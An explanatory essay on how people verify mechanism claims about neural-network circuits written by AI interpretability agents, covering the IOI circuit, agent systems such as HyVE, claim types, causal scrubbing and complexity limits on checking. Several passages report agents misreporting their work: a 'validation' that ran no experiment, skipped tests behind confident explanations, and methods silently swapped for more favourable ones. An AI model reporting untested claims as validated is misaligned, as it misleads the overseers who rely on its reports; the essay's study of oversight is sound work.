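# What it costs people to verify mechanism claims written by AI agents

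## Agents, circuits and the reports that people must check

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains what a trained neural network does by describing its internal parts. Researchers measure and alter the numbers inside a network while it runs, then state which parts produce a behaviour and what each part does. Such a statement is a mechanism claim. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that producing one by hand has typically taken several researchers a good deal of time.

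AI agents, which are language models that plan and run code and tools over many steps, can now do much of this work. Given a network and a question, an agent runs experiments and writes an explanation. Someone then has to decide how much of the explanation to believe, and repeating the whole investigation would use up the labour that the agent saved.

### Components and circuits

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A stack of layers updates a list of numbers for each token, and the model then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next position. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and a head's attention pattern records how much weight it gives each position. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers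 transform the information at a single position.

A component is any part of a model that researchers can study alone, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a feature. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a feature as a pattern of activity across many neurons that corresponds to one concept that people can understand. Researchers usually extract features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to describe the model's activity using a few items from a large dictionary.

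GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it predicts "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how it does this in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They named the task indirect object identification (IOI) and generated test sentences from 15 templates. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

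Their explanation was a circuit, a set of connected components that produces a particular behaviour. It contains 26 heads in seven groups, which together carry out a procedure that a person could follow: they find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

| Group | Heads | What the heads do in the Mary-and-John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
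| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | Send the same signal by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John", the subject |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
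| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

### Interventions

An attention pattern shows where a head draws information from, but it does not prove that the output depends on that information. Researchers test this with an intervention, in which they change an internal value and see how the output changes.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, since later parts of the network may depend on a component's usual output level, so they replaced the output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. This average kept the grammar but lost the information that one name occurs twice. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have kept that information, because one name occurs twice in all of them. If an agent reports only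 that it "ablated the head", the reader can't tell what information it removed.

Activation patching replaces a component's value on one input with its value on another. Suppose a researcher runs the sentence again with Mary doing the giving, saves one head's output, and inserts it into the original run. If the prediction shifts from "Mary" towards "John", that head carries information that helps decide the answer. Wang and colleagues mostly used a finer variant, path patching, which replaces the value only along chosen connections. They found that heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 had a large direct effect in favour of the correct name. They needed a different experiment to show that these heads copy names. They passed names through each head's weights and counted how often the same name came out among the top five candidates. This happened more than 95% of the time for all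 three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

When the team ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. A component can therefore matter a lot when the model runs normally and still look dispensable under ablation. With everything outside the circuit ablated, the circuit reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, a measure known as faithfulness. The team also listed checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads that it had skipped for lack of time, so even in this very thorough human study, it only partly tested some of the roles it described.

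An attribution graph covers a single prompt, whereas the IOI circuit covers a whole family of sentences. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes such graphs as a partial record of the steps a model took to reach one output. *Circuit Tracing* explains that researchers first build a "replacement model", in which more interpretable parts stand in for the MLP layers. The graph's nodes are input tokens, features and candidate outputs, and its weighted edges show how strongly one node influenced another. A graph for the Mary sentence would run from the tokens "Mary" and "John" to the prediction "Mary". *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) notes that the method holds attention patterns fixed. The graph could therefore show information about Mary reaching the output without showing why the name movers attended to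 Mary instead of John.

Raw graphs are too big to read. Birardi and Paulo put the graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, at 600 to 5,000 features. People sort these features into named bundles called supernodes. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the bundles include "Texas" and "say Austin", which suggests the model first finds the state and then its capital. The names are a reader's interpretation, and they are what most readers of the graph remember.

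### How an agent arrives at an explanation

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) sets out the routine most explicitly. Its system, HyVE, receives a circuit that somebody has already located and explains one component at a time. The agent first makes an observation. It writes down what it will measure and what pattern it expects, writes and runs the code, and summarises the result. From the summary it proposes a hypothesis, a short claim about what the component does. It then plans an intervention and specifies which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it before running the test and giving a yes-or-no verdict. If the hypothesis is refuted, the failed claim is added to the agent's notes and the agent proposes another. After the last component, it writes a description of each one and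 a summary of the whole circuit.

Haklay and colleagues ran a similar agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, on the IOI circuit. In each round the agent reads the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses and chooses its next experiments. Some of its choices were sensible. To test whether a head responds only to giving, it tried "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", and in another test it replaced the people with a company and a client. Across six published circuits the agent averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component. In a separate step, the language model sorted the components into groups like those in the table above. It ran no experiments for this step and only read the finished descriptions, so anyone who checks a grouping is checking a summary based on other summaries.

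When Haklay and colleagues asked the model directly about the IOI circuit, it recited attention heads and their roles from the published work without running any experiments. The agent did not rely on memory alone, since its accuracy dropped sharply once the researchers scrambled the experimental results heavily enough. Still, a correct report on a famous circuit is weak evidence that the agent reached its conclusions through its experiments.

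Khan and colleagues avoided the difficulty by testing HyVE on 84 small transformers with 163 components whose roles they knew from how the networks were built. Depending on the underlying language model, HyVE chose the right category of role for 67% to 79% of components. Its written descriptions scored lower, between 0.25 and 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually based their hypotheses on what they had observed, but problems arose later, when test plans were incomplete, code crashed or the agent left hypotheses unresolved. This makes review harder, because the part of a report that describes testing, with phrases such as "we validated this by ablation", is the part most likely to reassure a reviewer.

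Many other systems now write explanations of this sort. *SAGE* (2025) explains single features by dividing the work among four language-model roles, which explain the feature, design test texts, analyse the activations and review the outcome. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that both finds relevant features and explains them. *From Input to Output* (2026) presents an agent that connects what activates a feature with its effect on the model's output. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the grouping and description of nodes in attribution graphs, but it uses a fixed pipeline rather than an agent that chooses its own next step.

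The most ambitious of these projects also lets the agent choose the hypothesis. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system found "belief heads" in the model Pythia-1B, and that zeroing one head cut the model's accuracy at stating what another person believes from 0.86 to 0.34 while barely changing its general language performance. However, *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can design contrasts that rule out false candidates but frequently misinterpret the measurements. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that some tools for looking inside models have so far brought agents no clear gain.

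### What the reviewer receives

People can check very little from the prose and figures in an agent's report alone. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent should also hand over its plan, its code and data, and a walkthrough that explains how to run them. The plan is important because a reviewer can compare it with the code and notice if the agent, without saying so, swapped the intended method for one with more favourable results.

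Bai and colleagues also ask for the trace, the full record of the agent's prompts, code, settings, raw outputs and failed runs. A report on the name movers might include one successful patching experiment, and only the trace would show whether nine others had failed.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has its agents work in notebooks, files that hold code, results and commentary in the order the agent produced them. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* explains that agents using ordinary scripts left behind many near-identical files with names like "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py", and nobody could easily tell which one had produced the final figure. Access to the code can completely change a reviewer's verdict. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the computer scientist Chenhao Tan, a co-author of Bai's, describes an agent's report on an IOI-style problem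 in which the "validation" ran no experiment and only checked whether a node was on a list.

### The bottleneck and its three costs

Goodfire calls human verification the main bottleneck to scaling up agents' experiments, and Chenhao Tan says that by 2025 the bottleneck was reviewing and trusting experiments rather than getting agents to run them. Both are impressions from people who build tools for this kind of work, though Bai and colleagues did time their human reviewers, who took 2.2 hours per task on average. Goodfire attributes the bottleneck to the lack of a signal in research like a software test suite, which lets an agent keep working until everything passes. It adds that a backlog of unreviewed experiments does not stop researchers from working on related questions, whereas unreviewed software can leave them unable to change their own program. The backlog becomes a problem when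 somebody wants to rely on one of the results.

"Bottleneck" covers three resources, and a check that needs less of one may need more of another. Human time is the hours people spend reading, running and judging. Computation is machine time and language model fees. Expertise is the knowledge a person must already have for those hours to be useful.

Annotating an attribution graph costs far less with a language model than by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a model sort features into supernodes, which cost about $0.05 for a small graph and $0.60 for one with about 585 features. Fully annotating a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. The model's groups matched or slightly beat the human ones on automated measures of interpretability. On arithmetic prompts, though, its labels were too coarse to capture structure that researchers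 already knew about, and a reviewer without that knowledge could easily have accepted them.

Path patching can take a lot of computation even on a small model. It takes four passes through the network for each pair of sentences, and Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs. Scanning all 144 heads of GPT-2 small for a single kind of effect therefore takes tens of thousands of passes, though a machine can run them unattended.

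Expertise is harder to obtain. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built did not consistently find that pattern, so the team tested the head on 150 pieces of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The measurement was easy, but judging whether 42% is enough to keep the label takes someone who knows how such heads usually behave.

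## Splitting a report into claims that can be tested

The "previous-token" label was easy to dispute because it described one thing that a person could count. Sentences in agents' reports usually contain more. Suppose an agent writes, "Ablating this head lowered the logit difference by 1.2, which shows that it copies the correct name and that no other head is needed." That sentence combines a measurement with three claims: that the output depends on the head, what the head does, and that the model needs no other head. Rerunning the code could confirm the measurement without testing the other claims. So the reviewer's first job is to split sentences into claims that could each be false while the others are true, and to write down what result would show each one to be false.

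### Five kinds of claim

The claims fall into five kinds. The times below are rough estimates for a model the size of GPT-2 small and a reviewer who has the agent's code.

| Kind | Example | What would refute it | Rough cost of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | "Ablating the head lowered the logit difference by 1.2" | The logged code gives another number, or the run never happened | Minutes of human time, plus the original computation again |
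| Causal claim | "The output depends on this head" | The stated intervention does no more than the same intervention on comparable heads | Up to an hour of human time and some thousands of passes through the model |
| Role claim | "The head copies the name it attends to" | A rival description predicts the results of interventions better | Several experiments and hours of an expert's time |
| Completeness claim | "No other head matters" | Something outside the circuit turns out to do part of the work | No natural limit, since the search can always go on |
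| Generality claim | "It works the same way on other sentences" | One type of input, or one model, where it fails | Little for new sentences; a new investigation for a new model |

A causal claim has to name its intervention and state what else had been removed from the network at the time. Khan and colleagues give an example from Meta's Llama-3-8B, which adds three numbers using a circuit of attention heads and MLP layers. HyVE's first hypothesis was that one head was a main carrier of the third number, but ablating that head alone left accuracy unchanged. With two other heads already removed, ablating it cut accuracy from 41% to 12%. The claim "this head matters" therefore holds for the model without those two heads, but not for the intact model. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) adds that a reviewer must know exactly what the code set to zero, and that the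 effect must exceed matched controls on data not used to pick the head.

Completeness claims are harder to test because a circuit can work perfectly and still be only half of the explanation. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure excellent faithfulness and miss the other. To catch this, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared how well each did the task. If the whole model still does well and the circuit doesn't, something outside the circuit is helping.

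A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team could test only a few. Ten random subsets showed small gaps, and so did removing each group of heads in turn. Then the team built subsets one head at a time, always choosing the head that widened the gap, and found a gap of 3.09, against a full logit difference of 3.56. An agent that reported only the first two searches would have supported a false claim with accurate results. Tests of the MLP layers could mislead in a similar way. The model still performed well without any single MLP layer after the first, but it could not do the task with all of them removed.

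Reviewers can test a generality claim with little effort by writing new sentences. Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary's good day in the middle of the Mary-and-John story, so that both names occurred twice. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time instead of 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The S-inhibition heads also began attending to the second "Mary", which their published description does not cover. In the larger GPT-2 medium, some of the heads with a direct effect on the output did not attend to the two names the way name movers do.

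### What "tracks the subject" could mean

Role claims cause the most trouble, because the same wording can fit several interventions that give different results. Suppose a report says the S-inhibition heads "track the subject", which is John in the original sentence. The heads might pass on the name "John" or the position where John first appeared. Either would help the name movers avoid him.

Wang and colleagues separated the name and position signals by patching in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. In one set, random names replaced the originals, so only the position signal was still useful. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. In another set, the first two names were swapped, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". This kept the name signal correct but reversed the position signal, and the difference fell to −0.99, which means that the model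 gave "John" the higher logit. With both signals reversed, it fell to −3.16.

A simple formula fits all six combinations that they tried, with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name

A correct signal counts as 1, a reversed signal as −1, and a random name as 0. Place matters more than twice as much as the name. A reviewer who ran only the random-name test would see a drop of about 30% and could easily conclude that the heads carry the subject's name, which is the smaller part of what they do.

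"Place" is ambiguous too. It could mean the position counted from the start of the sentence or the distance between the two Johns. Lengthening the opening while keeping that distance fixed left the logit difference almost unchanged, at 3.57, which favours the second reading. Wang and colleagues still did not have a complete account of either signal.

Khan and colleagues describe a test plan with this flaw. One small network outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. HyVE hypothesised that a certain head computes this fraction, and planned to ablate the head and check whether the output got worse. The test could show that the head is needed, but not whether it averages over all earlier positions or attends mainly to the x's. The head averages over all earlier positions, and one of the agent's written descriptions of it got this wrong.

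### Turning a description into a prediction

The remedy is to restate the description as a prediction about what a swap will do. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple procedure faithfully summarises a more complicated system, gives a general way to do this. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose someone claims that the network adds the first two, stores that sum in one internal unit, and then adds the third.

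1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6. If the claim is right, the unit now holds 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run it on 1, 3 and 5, but replace the unit's value with the one from the first run.
3. The claim predicts 9 + 5 = 14, whereas the normal answer would be 9.

Repeating this over many pairs gives the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction. A network can add perfectly and still score badly if it computes the sums differently from how the claim says it does. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that ablation, activation patching and path patching are special cases of this framework. A reviewer can therefore ask for this kind of prediction whichever method the agent used.

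Causal scrubbing tests a whole explanation at once. The method, introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), requires the researcher to pair each important part of the network with a simple fact about the input. Each part's activation is then replaced with its activation on another input for which the same fact holds. For example, if a component only detects whether a number is even, its activation on a different even number should work just as well (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). Parts that are unimportant according to the explanation get activations from random inputs. All the replacements are made together, and if the explanation is correct, the network should perform as well as before.

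Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. On a scale where 100% is the normal model's performance and 0% is its performance against shuffled labels, the explanation scored 88% when it specified how two of the important heads got their information, 84% when it specified this for a third head instead, and 72% when it specified this for all three. A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, so it has more ways to fail. A reviewer who ranked two reports by this score alone would therefore tend to favor the vaguer one.

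A good score can also mislead when two facts about the input always go together in the test data, because scrubbing can't tell which of them a component detects. If the first name in every test sentence were the subject, for example, "tracks the subject" and "tracks the first name" would pass the same tests. An explanation can also look more complete than it is if it leaves out parts of the network that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) calls scrubbing impractical for somewhat complicated hypotheses, since the number of paths through the network grows exponentially. One of the inventors wrote, some months after publishing the method, that they no longer knew how to interpret the scores. For most role claims, a few well-chosen swaps like those of Wang and colleagues take less work and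 are easier to interpret.

### How well agents test their own claims

HyVE has to write a prediction of this kind before each test, and Khan and colleagues measured how well it did this. They used 84 circuits built from short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting. A compiler turned each program into a transformer, and retraining made the weights look more natural without changing what each component does. The team could therefore read the roles of all 163 components from the programs.

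For 17 components, people rated whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations and whether the planned experiment tested it. Both ratings run from 0 to 2. The last column covers the full benchmark.

| Model running HyVE | Hypothesis fits observations | Plan tests hypothesis | Code ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
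| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |

The three proprietary models each produced only one hypothesis that went beyond the evidence. Testing was weaker, and the model with the best plans also had the most crashes. If three hypotheses in a row are unsupported, HyVE keeps the last as a tentative explanation and moves on. A reviewer should therefore check which of a report's role claims are unsupported hypotheses kept in this way.

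The plan ratings are unreliable. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two raters' agreement was 0.37 on this sample and 0.46 on a larger one, compared with at least 0.80 when they judged whether a description was correct. The gap between 1.24 and 1.41 therefore means little. The low agreement also suggests that people with machine-learning training find it hard to say whether an experiment tests a claim, even with the claim and the plan side by side.

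Agents often skipped the test when they weren't following HyVE's fixed routine. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It made a causal intervention in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and inferred the task from the examples without loading the model in the other 4. Yet it identified the task as often as HyVE did, 77% of the time. Removing the testing stage from HyVE lowered its accuracy at naming the task by only 1 to 14 percentage points. A correct-sounding explanation is therefore poor evidence that anyone tested it, and the reviewer has to look for the intervention in the trace.

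An agent that only observes a circuit can mistake a signal for a cause. In the Llama circuit, zeroing the final MLP layer lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99%. The layer had looked like the place where the model writes its answer because, when the researchers converted its output directly into token scores, the right sum was among the top five on 57% of prompts. Gemini often made this kind of mistake and described 7 of the 10 components wrongly, while Claude described 8 correctly and the other 2 partly correctly.

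The three proprietary models date from the first half of 2026 and the Qwen model from 2025. Stronger models have since appeared, so the crash rates are probably out of date. Better coding alone would not fix the plans, since Claude wrote the most reliable code of the three proprietary models but the weakest plans. A full HyVE run with those three cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit in fees, so money is not the main constraint.

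### An invented report with 120 claims

In an invented example, an agent studies how a small language model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. It concludes that 26 attention heads find the repeated name, turn attention away from it and copy the other name. A reviewer splits the agent's report into 120 claims.

Some of these claims are load-bearing, meaning that the main conclusion would not hold if they were false. To find them, the reviewer writes the conclusion in one sentence, supposes each claim false in turn, and checks whether the conclusion still holds. It would still hold if one backup head did nothing, because Wang and colleagues found that the exact choice of backup heads made little difference in the real circuit. But it would lose its middle step if the heads said to turn attention away from the repeated name did not do so.

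| Kind | Claims | Load-bearing | What the load-bearing claims state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | 40 | 6 | The main experiments ran as described and gave the stated numbers |
| Causal | 50 | 8 | Altering a whole group of heads changes the output as stated |
| Role | 20 | 3 | One group finds the repeated name, one turns attention away from it, and one copies the other name |
| Completeness | 6 | 2 | No head outside the 26 shares the work, and the MLP layers do not choose between the names |
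| Generality | 4 | 1 | The circuit works the same way on sentence patterns that the agent did not use to find it |
| Total | 120 | 20 | |

The six records count as load-bearing because the other 14 claims in that column depend on them. Records and causal claims, the two kinds that take the least effort to test, make up 90 of the 120 claims. A reviewer who started with those could truthfully say that three-quarters of the claims had passed before anyone had tested what any head does.

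## Whether checking a circuit is easier than finding it

Suppose the model in the invented report is GPT-2 small. Its 144 attention heads form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible subsets, and roughly 3 × 10²⁸ of those have exactly 26 members, far too many to try. But once an agent has named its 26 heads, a reviewer can ablate them one at a time on 100 prompts with 2,600 forward passes (single runs of the model on one prompt), plus 100 unaltered runs for comparison. With another 100 passes, the reviewer can measure how well the 26 heads do with all the others ablated. On these figures, checking a circuit takes almost no compute compared with finding it.

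These figures overstate the advantage of checking, though, because nobody finds circuits by trying every subset. An agent that ablates all 144 heads one at a time on the same prompts needs 14,400 passes, about five and a half times the reviewer's 2,600. The true ratio is higher, because agents also spend passes on failed ideas that a reviewer can skip, but it is nowhere near 10²⁸. The reviewer's passes also test only whether the output changes when a single head is removed. They reveal little about heads that stand in for one another, as the name movers and their backups do. How much less work checking takes therefore depends on what the report claims about its 26 heads.

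### Quick evidence for a "yes" or a "no"

Complexity theory, a branch of computer science, sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. A problem counts as easy if the number of steps grows as a fixed power of its size, so that doubling a network multiplies the work by, for example, four or eight. For hard problems, each added neuron may double the work.

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check, such as Sudoku, an example in the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *On Trial*. As the grids get larger, solving them seems to take a brute-force search, but anybody can quickly check a completed grid. NP is the class of problems where a short piece of evidence can quickly confirm a "yes" answer. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Hardness results rest on the assumption,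 which nearly all computer scientists share, that no fast method exists for everything in NP.

For problems in the class coNP, the short evidence supports a "no" answer instead of a "yes". For example, if someone falsely claims that a Sudoku grid has no solution, one filled-in grid refutes them. If the claim is true, the only evidence may be that a complete search for solutions found none.

The polynomial hierarchy extends these classes with successive levels of harder problems. A second-level problem is to decide whether there is a candidate that passes every possible test. For example, a chess player might want to know whether there is a move that is safe against all possible replies. If a friend suggests a move, the player still has to go through the replies.

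### Which claims about a circuit are easy to check

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, applied these ideas to multi-layer perceptrons, networks that consist only of MLP layers. Their components are single neurons. They separate local claims, which cover a given set of inputs, from global claims, which cover every possible input. Write M(x) for the network's output on input x, and C(x) for the output of a circuit running alone. The question whether a circuit of at most u neurons suffices then has two versions:

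- Local: is there a C with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x) for the given x?
- Global: is there a C with at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x) for every x?

The local version is NP-complete. The global version is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which means it is as hard as any problem on that level.

The proof for the local version turns a puzzle about acquaintances into a network. The puzzle is to decide whether any four people in a group all know one another. The general version, in which both the group and the subset can be any size, is a classic NP-complete problem. The network has an input neuron, one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron switches on only if the neurons for both people are present and on, and the output switches on only if at least six pairs are on. Four people who all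 know one another make six pairs, so a working circuit of 12 neurons (the input, four people, six pairs and the output) exists exactly when the group contains such a foursome. A fast method for finding small circuits in every network would therefore solve the general puzzle quickly too. The network has four layers however many people there are, so the problem is no easier in general for shallow networks.

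If an agent names 20 neurons as a circuit, a reviewer can run them once and see whether the output turns on. If the agent instead claims that no circuit of 20 neurons works, the reviewer has to rule out every group of 20. In a network of 100 neurons, brute force would mean testing about 5 × 10²⁰ groups. Better methods skip many of these groups, but no known method is fast on every network.

The paper rates how hard it is to find circuits, and ratings for checking a circuit someone has already named follow mostly from the definitions.

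| Claim | Checking it on given inputs | Checking it on all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| These neurons alone reproduce the output | Easy: run them once per input | Hard: one failing input refutes it, but nothing comparably short confirms it |
| Removing these neurons changes the output | Easy: two runs per input | One failing input refutes it; no fast general way to confirm it |
| No circuit of this size or smaller reproduces the output | Hard (coNP-complete) | Harder still (second level) |
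| Removing any k of these neurons, or fewer, leaves the output unchanged | Hard (coNP-complete), but feasible for a short list of neurons | At least as hard |
| Every working circuit uses at least one of these neurons | A search for a working circuit that avoids them | The same search over all inputs |
| These neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Easy: read off their activations | The claim already names its inputs |

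Checking a circuit is easier than finding it when the claim is about what a named set of neurons does on given inputs. Finding a small set that reproduces the model's output, or one whose removal changes that output, is NP-complete, while checking such a set takes one or two runs of the model per input. For claims about which inputs a neuron responds to, finding and checking are both easy.

Checking a circuit has less of an advantage over finding one when the claim covers all inputs. If a reviewer could always confirm quickly that a given circuit works on every input, the search for such circuits would belong to NP, because the circuit itself would be evidence of a "yes" that could be checked quickly. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the search is one level above NP in the polynomial hierarchy, so no such quick check exists, assuming the two levels differ. They think this gap partly explains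 "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on a test set but fails on other inputs.

Claims that a group of neurons is dispensable are hard to check for a different reason. Neurons can back one another up, as backup name movers do for name movers, so testing them one at a time is not enough. A reviewer can test all 1,024 combinations of 10 neurons on each input, but each additional neuron doubles the work.

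Removing components one at a time can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing either one spoils the answer, so both look essential, but removing both changes nothing. An agent that has only tested components individually can say that no single component is removable, but not that the circuit contains nothing superfluous.

Reports also tend to speak of "the" circuit, as if there were only one. Adolfi and colleagues showed that counting how many circuits of a given size work is at least as hard as every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, even for a single input. They point out that when many circuits produce the same behaviour, a search is more likely to find one, but each is a rival explanation to the others. Easy discovery can therefore be a warning sign when a report claims to have found the only mechanism. A reviewer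 also can't settle for something close to the smallest circuit, since Adolfi and colleagues rule out fast methods for five standard kinds of approximation.

Agents and automated tools can find circuits because they solve an easier problem than finding a minimal one. A common method deletes one component at a time and keeps the deletion if the behaviour barely changes. This is fast and tends to produce something close to what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which works on the given inputs and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. Many of the other neurons may be unnecessary. When an agent's report describes a circuit as "minimal", its search could often have established only that the circuit is quasi-minimal.

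### From the test set to every input

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) measures the gap between local and global claims in a small example. The example concerns parts of the input, whereas circuit claims concern parts of the network, but the logic is the same. A decision tree classifies images of digits, each divided into 16 blocks that take one of four values. Eleven of the blocks are enough to recover every prediction on 510 test images, but the smallest set that is enough for all 4¹⁶ possible images (about 4.3 billion) has 15. A reviewer with only the test images would have accepted the false claim that 11 blocks are enough for every image. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas gives two images that match on the original 11 but receive different predictions.

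The figure of 15 came from comparing the endpoints of a decision tree, without running all 4.3 billion images. Each endpoint covers a box of inputs that share one prediction, so comparing the boxes covers every image at once. Without such structure the task is hard. Simas proves that, for a function given as a compact logic circuit, checking whether even one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete. Inspection is enough to show that a program doesn't need an input it never reads, but if the program reads an input without needing it, someone has to show that no case depends on it. Most heads in a transformer are like this second kind of input, since they write something on every sentence whether or not the task uses it.

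The Heidelberg Laureate Forum describes the problem of finding the smallest logic circuit that computes a given function. Anyone can verify that a proposed circuit computes the function by running every possible input, but only because the problem comes with a table of all the inputs and outputs. Language models come with no such table, and GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows more than 10⁷⁰ inputs of just 15 tokens.

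In practice, reviewers test global claims by looking for a counterexample, such as the sentence about Mary's good day that Wang and colleagues added. Finding one can refute a claim in minutes, but testing a thousand sentences without a failure doesn't prove it.

### How much the proofs say about a real report

The theorems describe worst cases. They show that no fast method works on every network, but most trained networks could still be easier. They also describe how the work grows with network size, whereas GPT-2 small has a fixed 144 heads. Many of the proofs assume that neurons are removed outright and that the output must stay exactly the same, while interpretability researchers usually substitute averages and accept a close match, such as the 87% faithfulness of the IOI circuit. Good software can also solve some NP-complete problems in practice. Adolfi and colleagues note that the local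 versions can be translated into satisfiability, a logic problem with well-developed solvers, but that the global version of the sufficiency problem has no efficient translation.

They defend the worst-case approach by arguing that nobody yet knows what structure trained networks have that might make the problems easier, and they read the experiments so far as evidence against such structure. Since transformers contain MLP layers, they expect the results to carry over to claims about single neurons in transformers. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle anything about 26 heads in one model. The proofs are more useful as a guide to wording. Claims that use "all", "no other", "smallest" or "the only" are hard to verify, but an agent can put these words in a report without doing any extra work.

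The invented report depends in part on the claim that no head outside the 26 shares the work. Ablating each of the 118 other heads alone on 100 prompts takes 11,800 passes, and ablating every pair takes 690,300, which is still feasible on a model this small. But there are about 3 × 10³⁵ possible groups, so the reviewer has to stop somewhere between pairs and all groups and assume the claim holds for the groups left untested.

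### Is evaluation easier than generation?

AI safety researchers have argued for years about a general form of this question. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. If so, people could hand safety research to AI systems and evaluate the results themselves. Leike's examples included formal problems, games, consumer products and academic research, where reviewing a paper takes far less effort than writing it.

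John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that people expect checking to be easier than finding because they think of problems in NP, which by definition have solutions that are easy to verify. Wentworth's counterexample is a program that eventually stops. A programmer can write one in a line, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program stops, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. Agents' reports also contain claims that are much easier to write than to check. An agent can write in a second that no other attention head matters, but a reviewer could spend months checking that claim.

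However, a reviewer doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. Someone who wants to convince others that a program stops can write one without loops, which they can check at a glance. Similarly, an agent could replace "no other head matters" with "ablating any other single head changes the logit difference by less than 0.1 on these 100 prompts", which a reviewer can settle with 11,800 passes. The digit classifier was checkable for a similar reason, since its tree came with it. Machine-checkable certificates take this further, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues them through circuit discovery with provable guarantees. So the disagreement depends largely on who decides the form of the answer. Leike's principle has a good chance of holding where reviewers can refuse claims they can't test, and Wentworth's objection applies where they have to take whatever the agent writes.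 But when reviewers insist on a testable claim, the narrower claim they get may no longer be the one the reader cared about.

Leike's position is more qualified than the slogan. In *Crisp and Fuzzy Tasks*, he counts coding competitions as crisp because an automatic checker can mark the answers, and holds that much of alignment research is fuzzy and therefore harder to automate. In *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think* (2026), Bowkis and colleagues class writing code for an experiment as crisp, but they concede that tasks which look crisp contain many judgement calls about details. This could apply to an ablation script, which looks crisp because it runs and returns a number.

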